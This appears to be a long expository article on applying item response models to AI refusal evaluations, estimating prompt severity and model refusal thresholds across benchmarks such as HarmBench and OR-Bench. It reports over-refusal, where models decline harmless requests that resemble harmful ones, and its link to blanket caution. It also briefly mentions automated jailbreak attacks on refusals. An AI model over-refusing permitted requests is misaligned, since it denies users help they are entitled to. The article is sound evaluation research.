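# Calibrating harmful-prompt severity with item response models for refusal evaluation

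## Refusal rates, refusal thresholds and item response models

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as those for instructions for building a weapon or help with stalking someone. Refusal evaluations test how well this training has worked and usually report a refusal rate, the share of a set of prompts that the model declines to answer. The same responses can also be analyzed with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. An IRT model predicts each answer from a property of the respondent and properties of the question. Applied to refusals, it places prompts and language models on one scale, based on how readily models refuse each prompt and how readily each model refuses.

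Refusal rates are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the prompts were, but most evaluators publish them without any measure of prompt difficulty. School marks have the same problem. The same pupil can score 90 per cent on an easy exam and 60 per cent on a hard one, so a teacher needs to know how hard the questions were to compare the two marks.

### Running a refusal evaluation

The evaluator uses two sets of prompts: requests that the model ought to refuse, and harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. The evaluator sends every prompt to the model, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or not. The judge may be a program that searches for stock phrases like "I can't help with that", a trained classifier, or a second language model working from written instructions. The evaluator then reports the percentage of refusals in each set,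 and any mistakes the judge made affect these percentages. Every refusal in the harmless set is an over-refusal, which usually happens because the request looked like a harmful one.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest study to apply IRT to such data, followed this procedure with 192 models and eight test sets. The researchers collected one answer from each model to each prompt at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word. For each test set, they used the judge its makers prescribe.

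The harmless prompts are there because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring robustness to attack, classes such blanket caution as a contaminant because it raises the score for a reason unrelated to robustness. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026), an article from the research group TAIRC, describes a 2024 comparison of 25 models from eight families. Models that refused toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.878. Newer models have since replaced those 25, and the test's makers acknowledged that some toxic prompts may have slipped into the harmless set, which would raise the correlation. Still, the association is strong, and a reader who saw only the results for toxic prompts would have mistaken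 much indiscriminate refusal for safety.

Four test sets recur in this field:

- HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of harmful requests with a standard procedure for checking whether automated attacks get past a model's refusals.
- SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues in the same year, consists of unsafe instructions spread over a detailed list of kinds of harm.
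- XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs 250 safe prompts of ten types with 200 unsafe ones, to catch models that react to alarming words.
- OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a harder subset of roughly a thousand, and 600 toxic prompts as a check on models that simply answer everything.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three of these. They dropped the prompts that no model answered and those on which every model scored the same, because the latter give no information about how the models differ. This left 296 prompts from HarmBench, 438 from SORRY-Bench and 1,318 from the hard part of OR-Bench.

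Laboratories report such percentages in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests first on the bare model through the API (the interface for programmers) and then on the consumer site claude.ai. On claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and includes advice on safety.

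| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, API | The same, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The "harmless response rate" in the first two columns is similar to the refusal rate, but it also counts answers that steer the user somewhere safe without declining. It excludes some answers that do contain a refusal. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative, flagged answers of this sort. OpenAI also considers both kinds of error, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor,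 GPT-5.6 Sol, at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

### The threshold behind the rate

If requests are ordered from plainly innocent to plainly dangerous, a model's refusal threshold is the point where it switches from answering to refusing. A new version of the model may have a threshold closer to the dangerous end, so that it answers borderline requests the old version refused. But if the test set consists mostly of flagrantly dangerous requests, both versions refuse nearly all of them, and the refusal rate hardly changes even though the threshold has moved.

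Anthropic's table suggests that a system prompt can hide a difference between models. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 give harmless responses to harmful prompts at almost the same rate on claude.ai (99.54% and 99.53%), but their rates differ by more than two percentage points on the API, without the system prompt. For every model in the table, the system prompt increases both harmless responses to harmful prompts and refusals of innocent ones. A model that had become readier to refuse in general would produce the same pattern.

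SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a starker case. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to several variants of OpenAI's model before its release. On a benchmark of requests about evading biological screening, an early variant rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated variant refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the complete product's results did not reveal the change in the model inside it. A second layer of protection hid this change, rather than a shortage of borderline prompts as in the imagined case, but in both cases very different models could produce the same published percentage.

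Conversely, the refusal rate falls when an evaluator replaces flagrant prompts with borderline ones, even though the model hasn't changed. Separating the effect of the prompts from that of the model requires a number for each prompt and a number for each model.

### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response models were developed to analyze people's answers to test questions. Frederic Lord set out a theory of this kind in 1952, and Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960. Allan Birnbaum worked out the two-parameter logistic model (2PL) in chapters of a 1968 book by Lord and Melvin Novick. For refusals, the language model takes the place of the test-taker, the prompt with its scoring rule is the item, and a refusal takes the place of a correct answer. A refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

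The 2PL gives the chance of a refusal as

P(refuse) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The model's strictness, θ, is its general tendency to refuse. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the strictness at which a model has an even chance of refusing it, because θ − b is then zero. The prompt's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of refusal rises as strictness passes that point.

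"Difficulty" is an awkward word here, because it runs backwards. A request for bomb-making instructions is easy to refuse. Even a lenient model declines it, so it takes very little strictness to reach an even chance, and b is low. The harmless question about a stuck process has a high b, since only an absurdly strict model would refuse it. To have severe prompts stand high on the scale, one flips both signs. Let s = −b be the prompt's severity location and t = −θ the model's refusal threshold. Then θ − b = s − t, and

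P(refuse) = σ(a(s − t)).

A model tends to refuse whatever lies above its threshold. A stricter model has a higher θ and a lower t.

Suppose a borderline prompt, such as a request for help opening a locked phone, has severity s = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2. A model with threshold t refuses it with probability σ(a(s − t)), where σ is the logistic function. For a model with t = 0, a(s − t) is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, so the probability of refusal is σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. For a more lenient model with t = 1, a(s − t) is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, and the probability falls to 27%. The quantity a(s − t) is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, or logit. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers the log-odds by a, which is 2 here, and so divides the odds by about 7.4. When a is 1, one unit on the scale is one logit.

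The same threshold shift affects other prompts quite differently. The values of a and s in this table are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formulas. The last column is explained below the table.

| Prompt | a | s | Chance of refusal, t = 0 | Chance of refusal, t = 1 | Information, t = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb-making instructions | 2 | 4 | 99.97% | 99.75% | 0.001 |
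| Opening a locked phone | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.79 |
| An ambiguous scene for a crime novel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 0.06 |
| Killing a stuck computer process | 2 | −3 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.01 |

Papers differ in which response they score as 1, and so in what a high θ means. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give a 1 to whichever response counts as correct in the test set. This is generally a refusal for HarmBench and an answer for the hard part of OR-Bench, so their θ for OR-Bench rises as a model refuses less. Either convention is mathematically valid because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), so swapping 0 and 1 only reverses the signs of θ and b. But scores from the two conventions cannot go into one table until the signs of one set are reversed.

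The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same curve for attacks on a model, with θ for the model's robustness and b for the strength of the attack. A prompt with a high b is then a sophisticated attack that few models withstand. A well-disguised harmful request will have a high b, and so a low s, however much harm an answer would do. The severity location therefore shows where models begin to refuse a prompt, which is not necessarily a measure of its severity.

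### Information and the Rasch model

The last column of the table shows how much a prompt narrows the estimate of a model's strictness. Statisticians call this its information, and for the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an evaluator learns most from a prompt about models whose threshold lies near the prompt's location. Information grows with the square of a, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information where P is one half. Information adds up over prompts, and the standard error of the estimated strictness is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. In the example, an evaluator would need nearly 590 prompts like the bomb request to learn as much about a model at t = 0 as from the single prompt about the locked phone. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about weak attacks, which do little to distinguish the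 best models because most models resist them.

Rasch's model is the 2PL with one value of a for all items, usually 1. The restriction has a consequence that matters a great deal for the comparison with refusal rates. Write x for the 0 or 1 that a model scored on a prompt. In the 2PL, the logarithm of the probability of all the model's answers is

Σ x·a(θ − b) − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))),

with both sums running over the prompts. The answers x meet θ in only one place, the sum of a·x, which is the number of refusals with each one weighted by the prompt's discrimination. In the Rasch model the weights are equal, and what remains is the plain count. Two models that refuse the same number of the same prompts then get exactly the same strictness, whichever prompts they refused. On a fixed set of prompts, in other words, the Rasch model ranks language models just as the refusal rate does.

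Equal changes in the refusal rate can correspond to very unequal changes in the threshold. If all prompts have the same location and a = 1, a fall in the rate from 51% to 50% corresponds to a threshold shift of 0.04 logits, while a fall from 99% to 98% corresponds to a shift of 0.70. Under either model, the expected rate never literally "stays put" when the threshold moves, but near the ends of the range it may change by too little for an evaluator to notice.

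With the 2PL, the ranking can also change, because two models with the same refusal rate may have refused prompts of different discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the extra parameter justified on all eight of their test sets, which include HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench as well as sets on truthfulness and medical questions. Discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each set, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of a common value.

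### Where the scale gets its zero and its unit

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so the analyst estimates them from a response matrix, a table of 0s and 1s with one row per model and one column per prompt. The estimates are the values that make this table most probable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated the prompts' parameters, averaging over each model's possible strictness. They then held those parameters fixed and took the most probable θ for each model given its answers. A model that has answered only some of the prompts still gets a θ on the common scale, whereas its raw refusal rate would depend on which prompts it was given.

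The analyst has to fix the scale's zero and unit by convention, because the data cannot determine them. Adding 5 to every θ and b leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that strictness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with θ = 1 is then about one standard deviation stricter than the average model in that collection. If someone added fifty very strict models and refitted everything, the same model with the same answers would get a lower θ. Only differences within one calibration are therefore meaningful. To compare two calibrations, the analyst needs anchor items, which are prompts assumed to behave alike in both, to put them on a common scale.

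Another assumption of the item response model is that a language model's answers are independent given θ. Refusals are correlated across a mixed group of language models, because one that refuses a borderline prompt is probably strict and will probably refuse the next. Under the assumption, this correlation disappears among models of equal strictness, so one can multiply the probabilities of refusing each prompt. A model at t = 0 would have a 0.73 × 0.56, or 41%, chance of refusing both the locked-phone request and the ambiguous crime scene.

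A test set can easily violate this assumption. If it contains ten rewordings of one request, a model that misreads the first will tend to misread the others, however strict it is. The formula counts them as ten pieces of evidence when there may be little more than one, so the standard error comes out too small. Policy areas can have a similar effect. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports a harmless response rate slightly below that of Opus 5, and again mainly because of illegal substances. If only strictness had changed, responses to borderline prompts in the other policy areas should have shifted as well. A single θ cannot describe a model that has become less strict about drugs and little else.

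## Scoring the answers and choosing a response model

A model's estimated strictness depends on how the evaluator scores the model's answers as 0s and 1s and which curve the evaluator fits to those scores. Researchers differ on both choices.

### Labelling the answers

Searching answers for set phrases takes less compute than any other way of judging them. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to". A helpful answer that begins "It's important to back up your files first" would also count as a refusal.

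*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, tested such a list against human labels. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them. A list of 31 phrases from HarmBench matched their consensus on 77.5% of the answers, compared with 90.0% for the trained judge that comes with SORRY-Bench and 94.0% for GPT-4o. The phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

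Phrase matching does better on XSTest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement with human labels there, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for over-refusal because it is easy to reproduce and close to human judgment on this test set. But the same paper's results suggest that phrase matching can mislead when used to track a model through training. On fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, it usually found more over-refusals than the classifier LlamaGuard-3. On the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, it found fewer (0.4% against 3.2%), probably because a base model doesn't decline in stock phrases. If so, some of the apparent change in strictness between the base and fine-tuned models is a change in wording.

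Better judges still need rules for borderline answers. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, and an on-topic answer with no usable detail counts as a refusal. A request for clarification counts as neither if the prompt was harmless but unclear. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two judges from different model families. They gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on whether models had complied with harmful requests.

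Many judges give grades, so the evaluator has to choose the lowest grade that counts as a pass. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, averages the grades that two language models give each answer on a five-point scale. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. Under this rule, the 81 models passed an average of 67% of the HarmBench items.

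In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient cutoff. GPT-5.2 judged responses to MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. It gave 5 to a clear refusal, 4 to a refusal with some general information that nobody could act on, 3 to a refusal that leaked useful details, and 2 or 1 to harmful answers. The researchers scored 4 and 5 as 1, and the rest as 0. A refusal with a paragraph of harmless background could therefore pass in this study and fail in the other. A stricter cutoff raises b for every prompt, especially for prompts that tend to draw such partial refusals.

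### Coding every prompt in the same direction

Test sets give models credit for answering harmless prompts. To estimate a model's refusal threshold, the evaluator instead has to score every refusal as 1, even of a harmless prompt, because a model with a low threshold refuses more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones.

Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 70 and 10. If the evaluator scores 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, A gets 90 + 70 and B gets 70 + 90, so both total 160. If every refusal scores 1, A gets 120 and B gets 80. The first coding measures how often the models respond correctly, so it doesn't show that A is stricter than B.

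The 2PL can't correct for mixed coding by itself. Analysts normally allow only positive values of a, so the chance of a 1 must rise with θ on every prompt. But if answering a harmless prompt scores 1, that chance falls as strictness (θ) rises. At best, the fit pushes a towards zero for the minority of prompts scored in the opposite direction from the rest, which discards most of the information they could provide.

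Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of mixing scoring directions. They averaged models' scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench, and tested how well 25 adaptively chosen prompts could reproduce the resulting ranking for models left out of the calibration. With the test sets' own coding, the rank correlation was 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench raised it to 0.96. For the average of all eight test sets, the reversal helped more than replacing random prompts with those picked by any of their selection algorithms. However, their main fits treat each test set separately, so flipping the signs of the published OR-Bench parameters would not put harmless and harmful prompts on one scale. That requires recoding the answers and fitting all the prompts together.

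A score of 1 for safety doesn't always mean that the model refused, either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) coded safe responses as 1 on six test sets. One of these is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge on which the safe response is a wrong answer, so a model that lacks this knowledge scores well without refusing anything. HarmBench has a milder version of the problem, because a quarter of its prompts ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues point out that success on these prompts depends mostly on what the model has memorized.

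### Fitting the prompts, then the models

Before fitting, the analyst removes prompts on which every model received the same score. If every model refuses a prompt, the likelihood keeps improving as b falls, so b has no finite estimate. If a prompt perfectly separates stricter from more lenient models, the estimate of a grows without limit. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped prompts whose variance across models was 0.01 or less when they selected short tests. With 77 models, one dissenting answer is enough to keep a prompt.

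A prompt that all current models refuse gives no information about those models, but a later model's answer to it would be strong evidence of leniency. The calibration would then have no b for weighing that evidence.

Evaluators also need to decide how to handle garbled or missing answers. Zhang and colleagues treated these answers, which made up only 0.7% of the data, as missing at random. That assumption would be riskier for a model that produces nonsense mainly when a request is dangerous.

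The usual way to estimate a and b is marginal maximum likelihood. It chooses the values that maximize

L = Π_m ∫ [Π_j P_j(θ)^x_mj · (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − x_mj)] φ(θ) dθ.

Here x_mj is the score of model m on prompt j, P_j(θ) is the 2PL probability of a refusal, and φ is the standard normal density. The expression in square brackets is the probability of the model's whole row of answers if its strictness were θ. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, giving more weight to common ones. In practice, a computer uses a grid of θ values. It calculates how plausible each value is for each model under the current a and b, refits every prompt's curve with those plausibilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. With few models the estimates can be unstable, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that pull extreme estimates back.

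Once a and b are fixed, each model's θ is the peak of its likelihood multiplied by φ. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

θ = Σ a(x − P),

where the sum runs over the prompts and P itself depends on θ. Each term is the gap between what the model did and what the curve predicted, weighted by the prompt's discrimination.

A model that refuses the bomb and locked-phone requests from the previous section's table, but answers the other two invented prompts, gets θ = 0.14. If it had also answered the phone request, θ would be −0.87. If it had instead also refused the ambiguous crime scene, θ would be 0.44. The two prompts have the same b, but the phone request moves θ by about 1.0 and the crime scene by only 0.3, because the phone request has a discrimination of 2 and the crime scene has 0.5. The factor φ also keeps θ finite for a model that refuses every prompt, since the likelihood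 alone would keep rising as θ increased.

### How judge errors bend the curve

Let r be the share of real refusals that a judge recognizes, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. If these errors fall evenly on all prompts, then

P(labelled a refusal) = f + (r − f)·P(refuse).

The curve now runs from f to r instead of from 0 to 1. The counts in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* imply that f is 4% and r is 56% for the phrase list, and 12% and 93% for the SORRY-Bench judge. Under the phrase list, a model that refused everything would appear to refuse barely more than half the time. The trained judge is far more accurate overall but has the higher floor. These figures are only averages, since real errors cluster on particular prompts and models.

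Endpoints, the online services through which researchers query a model, also add noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same endpoints repeatedly. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests with a trained classifier as the judge, repeat runs on an endpoint gave different scores for a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a cut-off to an answer's similarity to reference answers, the median was 25%. If each run flips a stable underlying score with probability e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so e is about 1.4% for Do-Not-Answer and 15% for TruthfulQA. With e at 15%, the item response curve would run only from 15% to 85%, and the prompts would seem to discriminate less than they do.

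The judge probably causes much of the gap, because a small change of wording can move an answer across a similarity cut-off without changing its meaning. Repeated answers would reduce this noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, though, because the prompts also differ and TruthfulQA doesn't test refusals.

Replacing the judge can also shift some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues regraded three models' answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2:

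| Model | Unsafe answers, GPT-5.2 as judge | Unsafe answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Change in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 28.8% | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 9.7% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.24 |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded percentages. GPT-4o mini shifted more than twice as far as Grok, and this gap would appear in a calibration as a difference in strictness. An equal shift for every model would be harmless because the prompts' b values would absorb it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe answers rose while DeepSeek's fell. All three judges agreed well by ordinary standards, with each alternative judge giving the same binary label as GPT-5.2 on at least 94% of these answers.

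### Rasch, 2PL, 3PL or 4PL

Two further models allow for a curve with a floor or a ceiling:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The three-parameter model (3PL) estimates a floor c for each item and keeps d at 1. The four-parameter model (4PL) estimates both. In exams, c represents guessing, since a pupil who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. In refusal evaluation, the floor can come from a lenient judge rather than guessing. If the judge marks some harmful answers as safe, even the most compliant model gets some 1s. In the formula for judge errors, f corresponds to c and r to d.

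Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four models to their eight test sets. They compared them by two criteria, for which lower values are better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of models, about 170. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter, and BIC adds about 5.1. The table gives differences from the 2PL, so a positive number means the 2PL did better.

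| Test set | Rasch, AIC | Rasch, BIC | 3PL, AIC | 3PL, BIC | 4PL, AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | +1005 | −632 | +1132 | +2772 | +2834 |
| HarmBench | +615 | −304 | −60 | +863 | +895 |
| SORRY-Bench | +1088 | −280 | +450 | +1821 | +1090 |
| Do-Not-Answer | +903 | −1560 | +1066 | +3532 | +3284 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | +578 | −1539 | +603 | +2723 | +2049 |
| OR-Bench, hard part | +787 | −3319 | +2880 | +6990 | +5756 |
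| Health-ORSC | +748 | +125 | +183 | +809 | +400 |
| TruthfulQA | +460 | −2089 | +1554 | +4106 | +2997 |

The 2PL beats the Rasch model on all eight sets by AIC. It also does so by the likelihood-ratio tests that rejected a common discrimination, which check whether a better fit could be due to chance. By BIC, the Rasch model wins on seven of the eight sets because BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the 1,318 separate discriminations reduced −2 ln L by about 3,400, or 2.6 each, which is more than AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter but less than BIC's 5.1. On Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, the reduction was about 5.7 each, so the 2PL wins by both criteria.

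Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its penalty and chose the 2PL. That seems right, since prompts clearly differ in discrimination, but 170 answers are thin evidence for any single prompt's a. Zhang and colleagues had about 6,100 answers to each prompt, counting languages and repeated runs, and both AIC and BIC favoured the 2PL. The two models' estimates of θ still correlated at 0.977, so the choice hardly affected the ranking.

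Stewart and colleagues got a very different result on HarmBench. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each one-dimensional model predicted them, using log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The 3PL scored 0.322, the Rasch model 0.330 and the 2PL 0.470. The 2PL includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its best possible fit to the training answers cannot be worse than the Rasch model's. Yet the AIC values that Stewart and colleagues report imply that it fit them much worse. The most likely cause is the approximate estimation method rather than the 2PL curve, so the result is not good evidence that separate discriminations hurt prediction.

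The 3PL improved AIC on only one of the eight sets, HarmBench, where the likelihood-ratio test also strongly supported it (p ≈ 10⁻²⁸). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest a lenient judge as the reason. The 3PL also had a small lead over the Rasch model in the data of Stewart and colleagues, but leniency is a less obvious explanation there because they required full marks from two judges. The copyright prompts could produce a floor in those data, since a model that never memorized a text passes without refusing.

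The other sets are weak evidence against floors and ceilings. On several of them the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL, which is a special case of it, so the optimization must have failed. The table mainly shows that 170 models are too few to estimate a separate floor and ceiling for each prompt. An evaluator with a sample of hand-labelled answers could instead set c and d from the judge's measured error rates, which would add no parameters to estimate.

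### Partial refusals

Scoring answers as 0 or 1 loses information when an answer declines one part of a request and fulfils another. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal and failure (irrelevant or nonsensical output). The first three categories are ordered, so they suit a graded response model, while failures should be treated as missing data.

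The graded response model gives each prompt one discrimination and several difficulties. If Y is 0 for a full answer, 1 for a partial refusal and 2 for a complete one, then

P(Y ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − b_k)), for k = 1 and 2.

When a = 2, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 0.5, a model with θ = 0 has an 88% chance of at least a partial refusal and a 27% chance of a complete one. It therefore has a 12% chance of a full answer and a 61% chance of a partial refusal. At θ = 1, the chance of a complete refusal rises to 73% and the chance of a partial one falls to 25%. An evaluator who merges the three grades into two keeps only one of the difficulties, b₂ if only complete refusals count as refusals or b₁ if partial ones count too.

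Zhang and colleagues tried the graded model on MultiJail and went back to binary scores. Most answers received a 1 or a 5, so the middle grades added little. The graded model's θ also correlated at 0.952 with the Rasch model's. Stewart and colleagues kept binary scores because they would have had to estimate each extra difficulty from the same 81 models, with few answers in some grades.

Both reasons are sound for ranking a varied collection of models but less convincing for comparing two versions of the same model. If the new version partially refuses where the old one fully refused, a cut that puts partial and full refusals on the same side will show no change.

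### When too much and too little both fail

In all the curves so far, the chance of a 1 keeps rising with θ. That suits an ability, since nobody fails an exam question by knowing too much. A tendency can be excessive. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed a model in which each item has a band from b_l to b_u, and a respondent succeeds if its tendency lies inside the band:

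P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low, the second when it is too high. With r now meaning half the band's width, the model uses a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These values make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and roughly one half at its edges. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, 57% at θ = 1 and 7% at θ = 2.

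Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the two-sided model reduces to an ordinary 2PL when one of its limits goes to infinity. Plainly harmful prompts have no upper limit, because no model is too strict to handle them correctly, so their curve only rises. Plainly harmless prompts have no lower limit, so their curve only falls. Since a falling curve for answering is equivalent to a rising curve for refusing, the two-sided model adds nothing to a 2PL with every refusal coded as 1 when the test set contains only these two kinds of prompts.

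A response model with a single-peaked curve becomes useful when the right response lies between refusal and full compliance. For example, a worried parent might ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for a toddler. A flat refusal fails the parent, and a list of doses without advice to call a doctor might too. If the judge records only whether the response was appropriate, the success rate should peak at moderate strictness, and a rising curve will fit badly. A 0 for "inappropriate" could also mean too strict or too lenient, and only the responses to other prompts can show which. If the judge can record how much the language model declined, the graded response model seems preferable because it keeps that distinction.

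The experiments so far concern other tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve language models to adopt seven levels of preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (a readiness to answer beyond what one knows). GPT-4.1 assigned the bands from written descriptions of each level, so θ didn't depend on which other models took part. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. There were clear failures, such as a correlation of 0.12 for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on introversion. One estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, so those answers barely constrained θ.

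Ultracrepidarianism is the closest of the four to refusal, since a model low on it withholds answers. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether models would respond correctly to 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks successes above failures, rose by about 0.02 on average when they added the ultracrepidarianism bands to 18 ratings of the abilities each question required. On six existing test sets, adding the bands for three tendencies raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a set it hadn't trained on, and by almost nothing otherwise.

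The same group has since released a much larger collection in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 8,376 items covering 28 tendencies, from altruism to Machiavellianism, but not refusal. The items are also a weak test of the two-sided curve, because every intended band extends to one end of the seven-level scale, so each item can detect either too much of a tendency or too little, but not both.

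The battery also shows roughly how precisely a language model can place items from a written description. GPT-5.1 rated the items without seeing the intended bands. It matched both ends of the band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level is a seventh of the whole scale, which is too large for detecting a small shift in a refusal threshold unless the errors average out over many prompts. They may not, because GPT-5.1 systematically made the shortest bands too long and the longest too short.

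## What item response models have done for language model benchmarks

Researchers had fitted item response models to tests of language processing for ten years before the refusal studies of 2026. Most of this work measured abilities such as knowledge or reasoning, so a 1 stood for a correct answer and θ for ability. The refusal studies used almost the same methods and also judged them by how well they reproduce an ordinary score.

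### Tests calibrated on people and on models

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, calibrated their test on people. They took 180 pairs of sentences from a dataset on textual entailment, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All five of the dataset's annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and only four had agreed for the other half, which the researchers treated as harder. Nearly 1,000 crowdworkers labelled each half. The researchers fitted a separate scale for each label, discarded pairs with flat or badly fitting curves, and kept 124. They then placed a neural network on these scales.

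| Pairs | Network's accuracy | θ | Percentile among workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment, easier | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45 |
| Contradiction, easier | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94 |
| Contradiction, harder | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96 |
| Neutral, easier | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66 |
| Neutral, harder | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67 |

The network's accuracy on contradictions was nine points lower for the harder pairs, but its θ was about the same. An evaluator of refusals wants the same stability, so that the estimated threshold doesn't change when borderline prompts replace flagrant ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from one network and the accuracies cover more pairs than the θ estimates do.

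The entailment row shows why a high score can mislead. The network got 96.5% right, but the average worker did about as well. The θ in that row is also rough, because every entailment pair on the scale had a difficulty of about −1.9 or lower, and items that easy give little information about an average respondent.

In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues applied item response models to leaderboards, the public rankings of language systems, treating the systems as respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports that Rodriguez's team studied how reliable the rankings were, which examples were informative and which had annotation errors. Spagliardi and colleagues cite the team's finding that fewer than 10% of the items determined most of the leaderboard as the motivation for shorter safety tests.

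### Shortening the test

If a few items determine most of a ranking, an evaluator can skip the rest. tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) used this to cut the capability leaderboards of their day to between 1% and 3% of their items.

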